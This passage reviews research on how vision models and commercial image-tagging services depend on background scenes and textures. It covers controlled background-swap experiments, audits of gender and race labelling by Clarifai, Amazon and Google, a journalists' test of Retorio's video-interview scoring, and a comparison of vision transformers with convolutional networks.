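The background gap compares only matching and random backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, on backgrounds with different degrees of mismatch. They made 1,137 empty scenes by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and filling the holes with an image-editing model.

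The first experiments tested objects and scenes separately. When objects were placed on plain black, plain white or random noise, the models' accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. Some of that drop may come from the odd look of a cut-out on a blank background, since this comparison has no matching-background control.

When shown only the empty scenes, six representative models averaged 13.3% top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which a model's first answer is correct). Random guessing among the 1,000 categories would be right 0.1% of the time. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 categories most similar to the missing object's, so a model shown a scene without its bird might still name another bird.

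For the main experiment, Bersch and colleagues made 953,862 composites. They ranked how different each pasted object was from the scene's original object, using the similarity between categories inside ten trained networks. Accuracy fell steadily as the difference grew, by about 9 to 19 points from the most similar pairs to the least similar. The average drop was 14.5 points, or 9.9 after the team adjusted for the objects' size and position and for some cut-outs and scenes being harder than others. The decline remained in all 35 models.

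Natural scenes mostly interfered with recognition as the mismatch between object and background grew. In built environments such as roads, halls and stadiums, accuracy more often rose for less related objects. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations. Most workplaces are built environments, so an office may not mislead a model about the people in it as much as a lake misleads it about a bird.

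The team also examined how a vision transformer fails. In some errors, many patches of the image still pointed to the correct object, but the model's final answer was wrong. The correct category was among its top five answers in 98.7% of these cases, so a model can detect an object and still mislabel it. Most of the extra errors at large mismatches, however, occurred when few patches identified the object.

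A fall in accuracy is weak evidence that a model relies on the background unless the experiment controls for other changes. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used an image generator to place objects from 33 categories against 20 types of background. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.78 points, with almost no loss for some categories and more than 50 points for others. But the generator may also have altered the objects, and the study had no regenerated images with matching backgrounds for comparison.

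They separately identified the image regions behind CLIP's errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The background accounted for only 9.1% of those errors, while 46.6% were confusions between similar-looking categories, such as two species of ape. Ordinary photographs usually have helpful backgrounds, so the 9.1% can't be used to estimate how much of the 23.78-point fall came from the scene. But models also make many mistakes that have nothing to do with backgrounds, so a test should not attribute every error to the background.

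### Waterbirds and its controlled swaps

Waterbirds tests whether a model can tell water birds from land birds. Researchers built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. In the training images, 95% of the birds are on the matching background, so a model can score well by classifying the background.

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, ran a more controlled test with the dataset's birds. They made four composites for each of the 5,794 test birds, 23,176 in total, and kept each bird's position and size fixed. They gave these to two versions of CLIP and to SigLIP, a similar vision-language model. For each swap, they measured the change in the margin, which is the difference between the model's scores for "water bird" and "land bird".

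As a control, they swapped backgrounds of the same type, such as one water scene for another. Swaps between land and water moved the margin 1.67 times as far as these control swaps in OpenAI's CLIP, 1.56 times as far in a CLIP model trained on a public LAION collection and 1.39 times as far in SigLIP, so the type of place affected the margin. In all 12 comparisons, moving mismatched birds to their usual background raised accuracy and moving birds away from it lowered accuracy.

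Replacing one background with another of the same type moved the margin 60% to 72% as far as changing the type did, so a test without this control would exaggerate the effect of scene type. The shifts within a type could come from colour, texture, particular objects in the scene or traces of the pasting.

Sahoo and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about fairness to people. The warning applies to all of these object experiments. The experiments show that scenes can change a model's answer when the object stays the same, but they don't include job labels or perceived gender.

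### Wood panelling and other borderline cases

The wood panelling in the judge's courtroom is part of the scene because it lies outside the person. It is also a texture, which Geirhos and colleagues define as a region whose visual statistics are the same throughout. A model that associated panelling with male judges would therefore be relying on both a scene and a texture.

Neither smoothing nor a background swap would isolate that cue. Smoothing would flatten the wood grain, but also the weave of the robe and the judge's hair. A swap would remove the panelling along with the bench and everything else. Two more selective edits would work better:

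- **Change the texture and keep the layout.** An editor could repaint the panelled walls as white plaster and leave the bench and chair in place.
- **Keep the texture and change the layout.** An editor could put the judge in front of a plain panelled wall, with no courtroom furniture.

If the model's answer changed only after the first edit, it was probably using the panelling. If it changed only after the second, the furniture or layout mattered more. The object studies above replaced or removed whole backgrounds, so their results cannot distinguish reliance on texture from reliance on scenes.

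Repeated objects can also form a texture. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of bottles, which have a shape individually but form a texture when many are side by side. The shelves behind a bartender and the law books behind a solicitor may also form textures, which a model could use without recognising any individual bottle or book.

Burgert and colleagues found some evidence that texture matters more when the task is to classify places. They repeated their tests on aerial images, whose categories include kinds of land and buildings. Removing texture lowered accuracy much more for models trained on these images than for models trained on ordinary photographs. Aerial views of fields and housing estates look little like offices, so this is only weak evidence that scene cues in workplace photographs may be partly textural.

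Texture can also appear on the person. Camouflage, for example, is a repeated pattern that helps identify a soldier, and swapping the background doesn't remove it. Held objects, such as a mop or a judge's gavel, count as scene context because they lie outside the person's body, but whoever cuts the person out of the image must decide whether to keep them. If they are removed along with the room, the test will overstate how much the model relied on the room itself.

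### Why a texture fix can leave scene reliance in place

Training on repainted photographs discourages models from relying on texture by making surface detail uninformative. But a repainted picture of a judge would still show the bench, the high-backed chair and the outlines of the panels. If most judges in the training data were men, that scene would predict "man" as well as it did before repainting. The training would not discourage the model from using the scene, and might make the model rely on it more because texture would no longer be informative.

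In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested ways to reduce ResNet-50's reliance on each cue. They retrained only the network's last layer, using either repainted photographs or photographs with altered backgrounds. The texture gap here is the accuracy lost when the test photographs are repainted, and the background gap is as Xiao and colleagues defined it.

| Training of the last layer | Texture gap (points) | Background gap (points) |
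|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 5.19 |
| Repainted photographs | 64.0 | 5.66 |
| Altered backgrounds | 68.4 | 4.67 |

The texture fix reduced the texture gap by more than five points, but the background gap rose by 0.47 points. Li and colleagues describe this rise as amplification, in which weakening one shortcut strengthens another. The rise amounts to about 19 images if the test set has the 4,050 photographs that Xiao and colleagues describe, so it could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude only that the texture fix did not reduce the background gap. Both fixes retrained only the last layer, which limits how much either could have helped.

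Amplification was much clearer in UrbanCars, a dataset that the same team built with two scene cues. Each image shows a city car or a country car on a city or country background, with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object usually match the car. With standard training, accuracy fell by 15.4 points when only the background was unusual. Four correction methods that used labels for the extra object, but not for the background, increased that loss to between 19.1 and 60.2 points. If correcting for one part of a scene can increase reliance on another, there is little reason to expect that correcting for texture will reduce reliance on scenes.

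Adversarial training can make a model appear to rely more on shape while it relies more on backgrounds. In this method, developers train a model on images that an algorithm has altered slightly to cause mistakes. Kim and colleagues report that such training greatly increases shape preference when measured with the 2018 images, but does not change it significantly on their own test. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, compared twenty adversarially trained models with standard ones and found that the adversarially trained models relied more on backgrounds.

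They offer a mathematical explanation based on a simple linear model. Suppose the attacking algorithm can change an image only by a limited total amount. If the model uses only the object, the attacker can apply all of that change to the object. If the model also uses the background, the attacker has to divide the change between the two, so a cue that is normally less reliable becomes worth using. The argument depends on the type of limit, because when the limit applies separately to each feature, the attacker can alter the background without having to change the object less. The model then gains from using the background only if the background features are large compared with the permitted change.

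Recent work on vision-language models also supports measuring each cue separately. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) tested 18 models for reliance on scene context and on written text in the image, which is a different cue from texture. To test reliance on scene context, they erased an object, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked each model whether the object was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited image. Models that relied heavily on one cue did not consistently rely on the other, but the sample was too small to rule out a link in either direction (rank correlation −0.34, 95% interval −0.76 to 0.20).

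Real photographs contain more shortcuts than a developer is likely to list, so any set of edits will probably leave some uncorrected. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) calls this partial coverage and notes that there is still no theory of when correcting some shortcuts will strengthen the others.

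## Audits of commercial image-tagging services

The controlled background swaps described so far used birds, dogs and other objects. *To “See” is to Stereotype* (Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2020) swapped the backgrounds behind people and tested image-tagging services already in commercial use.

Amazon, Microsoft and several smaller firms sell image tagging as an online service, which developers can add to an app without training their own model. Barlas and colleagues report that the dating app Hinge used one such service, Clarifai, to track the looks of the people whose photographs each user viewed. Customers can't inspect the model or its training data, and they don't get a full list of the tags it might return. An outsider can still audit the service by sending it chosen pictures and comparing the tags that come back.

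Four of the five researchers had already tested tagging services on images without background scenes. In *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*, Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues (2019) sent six services 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, which psychologists built for experiments. Everyone in it wears the same grey T-shirt and faces the camera against a white background. The tags for three of the women show that errors occur even without a scene. Microsoft's service reported a necktie on all three, and Imagga's tagged all three "man" and "handsome". Clarifai tagged a Black woman as both "man" and "woman", and also as "athlete", although everyone was dressed alike.

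### Adding eight scenes

For the second audit, the team cut the 597 people out of their white backgrounds and pasted each into the middle of eight photographs of empty places, producing 4,776 composites. In December 2019 they collected tags for the composites from Amazon Rekognition, Clarifai, Imagga, IBM Watson and Microsoft Computer Vision, and compared them with the tags for the original portraits.

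The researchers used labour statistics and earlier research on job stereotypes to pick four places they intended to be feminine and four they intended to be masculine. To check these choices, they had 50 crowdworkers rate each empty scene from 0 (feminine) to 10 (masculine). The median rating was 0 for the wedding dress shop, 9 for the mechanic's garage, and 5, or neutral, for both the kindergarten and university classrooms.

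The team counted an image as "woman" if the service returned more feminine than masculine tags, "man" if it returned more masculine ones, and "neither" otherwise. They compared these results with the self-reported gender of the people in the portraits. There were 307 women and 290 men, so a perfect service would score 307 / 290 / 0 in every row below.

| Background | Crowdworkers' rating | Clarifai: woman / man / neither | Amazon: woman / man / neither |
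|---|---|---|---|
| None (white) | – | 128 / 359 / 110 | 329 / 67 / 201 |
| Wedding dress shop | 0 | 370 / 115 / 112 | 9 / 46 / 542 |
| Baby nursery | 4 | 217 / 325 / 55 | 40 / 148 / 409 |
| Home kitchen | 4 | 191 / 334 / 72 | 18 / 73 / 506 |
| Kindergarten classroom | 5 | 164 / 412 / 21 | 0 / 21 / 576 |
| University classroom | 5 | 173 / 283 / 141 | 126 / 348 / 123 |
| Professional kitchen | 7 | 57 / 342 / 198 | 5 / 177 / 415 |
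| Sports bar | 7 | 250 / 307 / 40 | 31 / 43 / 523 |
| Mechanics garage | 9 | 17 / 404 / 176 | 0 / 208 / 389 |

Clarifai labelled 128 people as women when the images had no background, 370 when the background was the wedding dress shop, and only 17 when it was the garage. At least 63 of the 370 were men. The faces, clothes and expressions were the same each time, so the background must have caused the difference.

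Barlas and colleagues also report an F1 score for each label, which makes it possible to work out roughly who received the wrong one. F1 is twice the number of correct uses of a label, divided by the number of times the service used it plus the number of people who should have received it. Solving for the correct uses gives these estimates for Clarifai, which could be off by two or three people because the published scores are rounded:

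| Background | Women labelled "woman" (of 307) | Women labelled "man" | Men labelled "woman" (of 290) | Everyone labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (white) | 128 | 70 | 0 | 70% |
| Wedding dress shop | 298 | 0 | 72 | 69% |
| Kindergarten classroom | 164 | 124 | 0 | 76% |
| Sports bar | 245 | 35 | 5 | 87% |
| Mechanics garage | 17 | 116 | 0 | 51% |

In the garage, Clarifai recognised nearly all of the men, but it gave most of the women no gender label and labelled about 116 of them as men. In the wedding dress shop, it recognised almost every woman but only 115 of the 290 men.

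### How well stereotypes explain the pattern

Those two scenes fit a stereotype, and Barlas and colleagues conclude that Clarifai identified women more often in feminine settings and men more often in masculine ones. The other six scenes fit this pattern less well.

The sports bar is the clearest exception. The team chose it as a masculine setting and crowdworkers agreed, yet it raised Clarifai's count of women to 250, above the counts for the nursery and the home kitchen. The kindergarten raised the count of women from 128 to 164, as predicted, but it also raised the count of men from 359 to 412, because Clarifai left far fewer people unlabelled. By the estimates above, Clarifai mislabelled slightly more women as men in the kindergarten than in the garage.

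The ranking of the eight scenes by the crowdworkers' ratings agrees moderately with their ranking by the share of women among the people Clarifai gave a gender. The rank correlation is 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and with only eight scenes that could be chance. Leaving out the sports bar would raise the correlation to 0.91, but there is no independent reason to leave it out.

Some of the gender tags may also have described the place more than the person. The team's feminine tags included job words such as "hostess", and their tags for recognising the wedding shop included "bride". If "bride" also counted as feminine, a rack of wedding dresses could have led the team to count a man as a woman without affecting how the model processed his face. The equivalent word for the sports bar was "barmaid", but it can't have caused many such errors, since nearly everyone Clarifai labelled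 as a woman there was a woman.

A bigger problem, which the team acknowledges, is that they used only one photograph per place. The wedding shop differs from the garage in colour, lighting and clutter as well as in what people do there, and any of these could have changed the labels. In Sahoo and colleagues' bird experiment, even exchanging one water scene for another changed the models' scores considerably. Testing a second garage and a second wedding shop would have shown how much of Clarifai's shift came from the kind of place.

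The audit also had no neutral scene for comparison. Its baseline was a white background, and Clarifai's count of women was higher in six of the eight scenes than on white, so adding almost any scene may have helped it recognise women. A stronger test would have compared the nursery with a neutral scene, such as a park or a brick wall.

### What happened at the other services

Amazon's service mostly stopped using gender tags once the portraits had a scene behind them. With the kindergarten background, it gave no gender tag to 576 of the 597 people. Barlas and colleagues expected some of this, because each service returns a limited number of tags, and tags for the room leave fewer for the person.

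The gender tags that remained went mostly to men. Amazon had labelled almost five times as many people women as men on white backgrounds, but it labelled more people men than women in all eight scenes. The number labelled as men rose most in the university classroom, from 67 to 348. By the same F1 calculation, the service labelled about 281 of the 290 men correctly there, up from 66 on white. In the garage it labelled about 204 of the men correctly and none of the women as women. The garage result could reflect a stereotype about mechanics, but a stereotype about masculine places can't account for the whole shift. Crowdworkers rated the classroom as neutral, and the nursery also raised the number of people labelled as men, to 148, and cut the number labelled as women from 329 to 40.

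Two of the remaining services identified so few women on plain backgrounds that the scenes could add little. Imagga labelled one person as a woman and 465 as men, and Microsoft labelled 13 as women and 434 as men. Barlas and colleagues note that Microsoft's count of women rose in all four feminine scenes, but it also rose in three of the masculine ones and was higher in the professional kitchen (84) than in the wedding shop (75).

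IBM Watson assigned a gender to almost nobody in seven of the scenes, but in the nursery it labelled 60 people as women and 86 as men. It returned a relevant tag for the nursery in fewer than 1% of the images, which may have left more tags for the person, though it also never recognised the kindergarten, where it assigned a gender to only four people.

### Race and the stability of descriptions

To compare racial groups, the team sorted each image's tags by theme, such as gender, emotion, occupation or directly visible details. They then measured how much the mix of themes changed between a person's plain portrait and an image of them in a scene. The measure, cosine distance, is 0 when the mix stays the same and grows as it changes. They did this for Clarifai and Amazon, the two services that most consistently recognised both scenes and gender.

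Clarifai's descriptions of Black people changed significantly more than those of at least one other group in six of the eight scenes. In the garage, the average distance was 0.291 for Black women and 0.264 for Black men, compared with 0.224 for white women and 0.204 for white men. Amazon's descriptions of Asian people changed more than those of at least one other group in seven scenes, although the comparison group varied. Descriptions of women changed more than descriptions of men in all eight scenes at Amazon and in three at Clarifai.

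These distances measure how much a description changed, not whether it became less accurate or more stereotyped. They also depend on which tags the service gave on a white background. There, Amazon used gender tags far more often for women than for men, so more of these tags could disappear when the background changed. With the garage background, the share of tags about gender, age or origin fell by 12.4 percentage points for women and 1.6 for men. The racial differences could have a similar cause. For example, if a service tags Black people's hair in plain portraits but drops those tags when a room appears, the distance will be large even if no new tag is offensive. The results do establish that the same edit changed descriptions of some groups more than others, which matters to anyone using the tags to compare groups.

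### The accuracy–fairness trade-off

Barlas and colleagues argue that designers must choose between a service that copies the human habit of stereotyping people by their surroundings, and so guesses gender more accurately, and one that avoids stereotypes but guesses less accurately. They give Clarifai as an example of the first. Its F1 score for women was 0.59 on white backgrounds and between 0.70 and 0.88 in the four feminine scenes.

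The comparison with people draws on linguistic expectancy bias, the theory that people describe someone who fits expectations in abstract terms ("doctor") and someone who does not in concrete ones ("man in white"). In the wedding shop, abstract tags made up 21.6% of Clarifai's tags for women and 18.0% for men, which fits the theory. In the garage, the shares were 5.2% and 5.5%, which did not differ significantly.

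The numbers give less support to the trade-off itself, since neither of the two strongly gendered scenes, the wedding shop and the garage, made Clarifai more accurate overall. It labelled about 70% of people correctly on a white background and 69% in the wedding shop, where it labelled more women correctly but fewer men. In the garage, it labelled only 51% correctly. Among the five backgrounds in the table of estimates, it was most accurate in the sports bar, where its labels went against the stereotype.

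One reason is that the audit put the same people in every scene, about half of them women. Real photographs of garages show mostly men, so a service that leans towards "man" would be right more often on them, as in the boardroom example at the start. Whether stereotyping improves average accuracy therefore depends on who is in the test photographs. If it does so on a collection of mostly male garage photographs, the service still mislabels more of the women in them.

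The audit measured gender tags and touched on occupation only as one of several themes. It gives no figure showing whether a woman in the garage was less likely than a man to be tagged "mechanic".

### Same job, different labels

Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, instead compared people with the same job. They collected official portraits of members of the 115th US Congress (2017–2019) and sent them to Google's tagging service, Cloud Vision. They also collected 198,170 images the members posted on Twitter between January 2017 and June 2018, and paid crowdworkers to check the labels on 9,250 of them.

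Google's service detected a person less often when that person was a woman. In the portraits, which show one person filling most of the frame, it found 75.5% of the women and 85.8% of the men. Among the people crowdworkers could see in the Twitter images, it found 25.8% of the women and 45.3% of the men.

The labels differed too. After adjusting for race, age and party, Schwemmer and colleagues estimated these averages per portrait:

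| Type of label | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical traits and body | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Occupation | 3.0 | 4.7 |

"Television presenter" was the only job label that Google gave to women more often than to men. Men more often received "white collar worker", "spokesperson" and "military officer". The same analysis showed no substantial differences by race, but it compared white members with everyone else as a single group.

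The paper's main point is that crowdworkers mostly agreed with the labels. A service that returns about five labels must omit most of what is true of a picture, so every label can be correct while the selection is biased. Google gave the label "hairstyle" to more than half of the women and almost none of the men, even though women were only 1.1 times as likely to have visible hair. Google labelled over 90% of the women and under 25% of the men as smiling. The researchers counted 91% of the women and 86% of the men as smiling, although they warn that smiles are hard to judge.

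None of this can be attributed to backgrounds, because the portraits of women and men show different people, with different hair, clothes, jewellery and make-up. Their settings also vary somewhat. Most members posed in front of a plain backdrop, some had a flag or two beside them, and some sat in an office. The study did not match the portraits on such details, so if more of the men had flags, for instance, that could have produced a few extra "official" labels. The Twitter images are even less controlled, since men and women in Congress may post different kinds of picture.

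The plain backdrops suggest that the person was enough to produce much of the difference. When Schwemmer and colleagues sent the portraits to two other services, Microsoft's returned "kitchen" and "cake" for some of the women, though the portraits showed no kitchen or food. Amazon's returned "home decor", "girl" and "kid" for women, though nobody in the collection was younger than 34. The "kitchen" label looks like the reverse of what happened in the wedding shop, because the service may have inferred a place from a woman's appearance.

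Measuring how much the background affects the tags would require swapping backgrounds, such as flags and offices, between the photos of congresswomen and congressmen. Barlas and colleagues made a similar swap, but the people in their photos wore identical T-shirts, and their final results did not include Google's service.

### Google removes "man" and "woman"

The study originally included Google. In February 2020, two months after the researchers collected their tags, Google stopped labelling people in images as "man" or "woman", and the researchers dropped Google's results. Schwemmer and colleagues' detection rates for Google also date from before this change.

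Google told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance" and that its service would return a label such as "person" instead. Google cited its principle of not creating or reinforcing unfair bias. VentureBeat asked Microsoft and Amazon whether they would do the same but had received no answer when it published its article.

The article also describes a test from the previous autumn by Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder. Systems from Amazon, Clarifai, Microsoft and others correctly labelled the gender of more than 95% of the men and women who were not transgender. They mislabelled trans men as women 38% of the time, and were wrong for every person with no gender identity because they had no label for them. The 95% figure is far higher than the taggers' result on the plain portraits. Barlas and colleagues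 point out that companies sell separate face-analysis tools, often trained specifically on gender, which may behave differently from the general taggers in their audit.

Removing the labels for men and women prevents the particular mistake that Barlas and colleagues counted, because a service without those labels can't call a man a woman when the background is a wedding shop. Wang and Russakovsky recommended a similar remedy a year later.

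Removing the gender labels does not affect the labels that Schwemmer and colleagues found to be unevenly distributed, such as "hairstyle" and "television presenter", because none of them names a gender. A model could still assign "doctor" or "nurse" based on a person's appearance without printing "man" or "woman". Barlas and colleagues similarly say that dropping the tags does not solve the underlying problem. Google had removed a label before. Kyriakou and colleagues recount that after Google Photos tagged a Black software engineer and his friend as "gorillas" in 2015, the solution announced in 2018 was to remove the tag from the database, which critics called a workaround.

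### Video interviews and the bookshelf

Image taggers are rarely used to make important decisions about people, but software that screens job applicants can be. In 2021, journalists at Bavaria's public broadcaster tested whether backgrounds affected the results of one such product, which produced personality profiles from videos of applicants. Its developers said that it used voice, language, gestures and facial expressions.

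Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), a guide for journalists, describes how the team tested the software with several hundred clips. In some, an actress answered interview questions in different outfits, keeping her words and manner the same. For others, video producers digitally altered recordings of a more diverse group of people. Each comparison changed one factor. According to the broadcaster, the software assigned the same person completely different traits depending on the background.

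*A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, Inverse's news report on the test, identifies the company as Retorio, a start-up in Munich, and mentions a bookshelf used in the test. The guide includes neither detail. The software scored people on five traits that psychologists often use: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. When the journalists put a bookshelf or a piece of art behind an Asian test subject, he scored as much more conscientious and significantly less neurotic than in front of a plain wall.

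The actress also scored lower on conscientiousness with glasses and much lower on neuroticism with a headscarf. Darkening a Black woman's video lowered her agreeableness score and raised her neuroticism score. Changing the sound had little effect on the scores, although the company said that voice was part of the assessment.

Showing the same recording with and without the bookshelf is a stronger design than comparing different applicants. But Inverse gives no scores and describes the bookshelf result for one person, so it is hard to say how large the effect was or whether it would have been the same for a white man. The test shows that a scene could change a hiring-related judgement, but not that the effect followed a stereotype about any group.

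Retorio replied that the software took such factors into account as an ordinary job interview would. This is a weak defence, because the product is sold as a way to avoid interviewers' habits. *Template external applicant*, a letter Retorio drafted for employers to send to applicants, describes the software as a colleague "not influenced by your gender, skin color or dialect". That claim does not cover the room an applicant sits in, yet applicants usually record these videos where they live, and not everyone has bookshelves or a well-lit room.

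Retorio describes pre-screening video applications as one use of its product, alongside internal assessments and training. Drage and Mackereth (2022), in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, report that HireVue, a larger competitor, stopped using AI to analyse applicants' video after an external audit, and that Retorio and another firm, myInterview, were stepping in to replace it.

Bayerischer Rundfunk ran a separate test on four commercial services that rate how sexually suggestive a picture is. The journalists submitted more than 3,000 images, and the services rated pictures of women as suggestive more often than pictures of men. In a demonstration, a male reporter stood bare-chested on camera, and two of the services gave him low scores. When he put on a black bra, which covered more of his body, both rated the video as highly suggestive. The reporter and the setting were the same, so the bra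 caused the change. Clothing can act as a proxy for gender just as a room can, and replacing the background would not remove that cue.

### Audits and uses from 2025

The main results in this section describe services as they were in 2021 or earlier. Companies change these products without notice, so the results may no longer hold. For example, Clarifai may no longer label the same 17 people as women when they are shown in a garage.

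*Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) provides newer evidence that labels still differ by gender. It compared the labels that Clarifai and Amazon gave to face pictures of people with and without Down syndrome. In both groups, women received more of Clarifai's labels about looks, 316 compared with 135 for men, while labels about education went mostly to men. Some images received both "man" and "woman", as in the 2019 audit. The label counts are totals, so they also depend on how many pictures of each gender the researchers submitted. The pattern resembles the one in the congressional portraits, which came from a different company's service. The evidence has the same limitation, because the women and men are different people and the study did not vary the picture backgrounds.

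General-purpose assistants are harder to compare with taggers, because users can ask them to draw people as well as recognise them. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) tested drawing, using 965 generated pictures. Men appeared in 93.0% of the pictures for stereotypically male professions and 22.5% of those for stereotypically female ones. The prompts left gender open, so these results don't establish whether the same models would mislabel a real woman in a garage, where the picture itself contains evidence about her. Researchers have run recognition tests on open vision-language models, some with pictures of faceless workers, but commercial assistants may use different models.

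Researchers still use these services to measure the content of images. *Invisible in Search?* (2025), a study of how Google presents images of Holocaust victims in different countries, used Amazon Rekognition to predict the gender of the people in the search results and calculate the average share of women. It cites earlier work in which Rekognition performed about as well as human annotators at such tasks. Barlas and colleagues' results don't apply directly to this study, because they tested Rekognition's general tags and the study used its gender and age predictions. If those predictions also vary with the setting, a country whose search results showed different kinds of places could appear to show a different share of women. Researchers could check for this by pasting the same faces into several settings from their own search results and comparing the predictions.

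## Comparisons of transformers and convolutional networks

A model's architecture could affect how much it relies on the background scene. Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023), in *Biased Attention*, concluded that vision transformers amplify gender bias more than convolutional networks do. They attributed the difference to attention, which lets a transformer combine information from anywhere in the image. But Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, credited the same mechanism with making transformers less dependent on misleading backgrounds.

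### How a convolutional network combines distant regions

Each unit in the first layer of a convolutional network draws on a small square of pixels, often 3 by 3. A unit in the next layer combines a 3-by-3 square of first-layer units, so it depends on 5 by 5 pixels, and a third layer extends this to 7 by 7. The part of the image that can affect a unit is called its receptive field. Networks also shrink the grid of units at several points, so neighbouring units end up further apart in the original picture and the receptive field grows faster:

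new width = old width + (filter width − 1) × spacing between neighbouring units, in pixels

For VGG16, an older network with 13 convolutional layers, this rule gives a final width of 212 pixels, and the input images are usually 224 pixels wide. A unit near the centre of the last grid can therefore respond to a face and a conference table together.

Many convolutional networks then average each feature over all positions, a step called global average pooling, and compute a score for each job from the averages. If the score is a weighted sum, this is the same as scoring every position separately and averaging the results:

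score for "CEO" = average over positions of (weights × features at that position)

A face at the top of the picture and a table at the bottom can both raise the score, even if no unit has a receptive field that includes both. But pooling can't make the table count for more when the face looks male, because that requires a unit that covers both.

### How attention combines them

A vision transformer calculates three lists of numbers from each patch of the image, called a query, a key and a value. To update a patch, it compares that patch's query with the key of every patch, turns the resulting scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of the values. For all patches at once, the calculation is:

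attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per patch. QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of patches, and d is the number of entries in each key. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total, so the weights in each row are positive and add up to 1.

Suppose a photograph has only three patches, showing a face, a suit and a conference table. The table below shows an update to the face patch, using invented numbers. For simplicity, each value is a single number for how strongly the patch suggests business.

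| Patch | Score after dividing by √d | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Suit | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Conference table | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 4 |

The weighted average is 1.69, and most of it comes from the suit. If training had led to a score of 2 for the conference table, the table's weight would be 0.42 and the average would be 2.53. The model adds this average to its existing numbers for the face, so even after one layer, those numbers can include information about the furniture.

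The formula does not include distance, but transformers add position information to each patch beforehand, so training can make distance matter. Real models also run several of these calculations in parallel and use many more patches. For example, each image in Ghosal and colleagues' study had 576 patches, so every patch had 576 weights.

A transformer may still make little use of the conference table, because training could also give the table a weight close to zero. The architecture alone does not determine how much a model will rely on the room.

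### Eight models and four jobs

Mandal and colleagues collected photographs by searching Google for "CEO", "Engineer", "Nurse" and "School Teacher", and manually sorted them by gender. They built two training sets of 3,600 images each, with 900 for each job. One set had equal numbers of men and women in every job. In the other, 90% of the CEOs and engineers were men and 90% of the nurses and teachers were women. The test set had 150 men and 150 women for each job.

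They took four convolutional networks and four transformers already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on the new task. With both training sets and five repetitions, this produced 80 models. The main measure was:

accuracy difference = |accuracy after balanced training − accuracy after skewed training|

Both accuracies come from the same balanced test, so they should be about equal for a model that ignores gender. The average difference between them was 0.11 for the convolutional networks and 0.17 for the transformers.

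The paper also gives each loss as a percentage of the accuracy after balanced training. It does not list the accuracies, but dividing each loss by its percentage gives their approximate values.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Share of accuracy lost (%) | Implied accuracy, balanced training (%) | Implied accuracy, skewed training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 10 | 15.0 | 67 | 57 |
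| ResNet-152 | 18 | 24.2 | 74 | 56 |
| VGG16 | 10 | 18.4 | 54 | 44 |
| Xception | 6 | 10.0 | 60 | 54 |
| **Convolutional average** | **11** | **16.9** | **65** | **54** |
| ViT-B/16 | 17 | 39.2 | 43 | 26 |
| ViT-B/32 | 18 | 39.0 | 46 | 28 |
| ViT-L/16 | 13 | 31.0 | 42 | 29 |
| ViT-L/32 | 20 | 42.0 | 48 | 28 |
| **Transformer average** | **17** | **37.8** | **45** | **28** |

The two groups overlap, since ResNet-152 lost as much accuracy as ViT-B/32. Of the 70 ways to divide these eight losses into two groups of four, 4 (about 6%) would give the transformers a total at least as high as the observed total. Eight models provide only weak evidence about architectures in general.

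### Low accuracy and unequal training

After skewed training, the transformers scored 28%, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four jobs. A model that identified gender perfectly and used nothing else would also score 25%. It would label every man a CEO or an engineer, which is wrong for the half of the men in the test who are nurses or teachers, and it could only guess between the two jobs for the other half. The transformers may therefore have relied almost entirely on gender, or they may have learned very little.

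Mandal and colleagues report only overall accuracy, but separate accuracies for men and women in each job would distinguish these explanations. A model that relied on gender would recognise male CEOs far more often than female ones, while a model that had learned little would do badly on both.

The transformers were also about 20 points behind after balanced training, which suggests that the fine-tuning suited them poorly. The team had chosen older, simpler models to isolate the effect of architecture, but the amount of retraining also differed. They retrained every layer of the transformers, but only the last two blocks of convolutional layers and the new layers added on top in the convolutional networks.

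*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that earlier blocks of a network typically help encode a spurious cue, while later blocks contribute to forgetting the genuine one. Freezing the early layers may therefore have protected the convolutional networks from the skewed photographs. The same study found that no single layer was responsible and advised fitting layer-freezing methods to the dataset and architecture, so its findings don't establish how large the effect was here.

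### The association score

Mandal and colleagues also measured whether a model's internal features for a job were closer to its features for men or for women. For one photograph of a person at work, the score is:

association = average similarity to photographs of men − average similarity to photographs of women

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If a photograph of an engineer had an average similarity of 0.60 to the men and 0.42 to the women, its score would be +0.18. The job's score is the average over its photographs, which included equal numbers of men and women, so a score near zero would indicate no bias.

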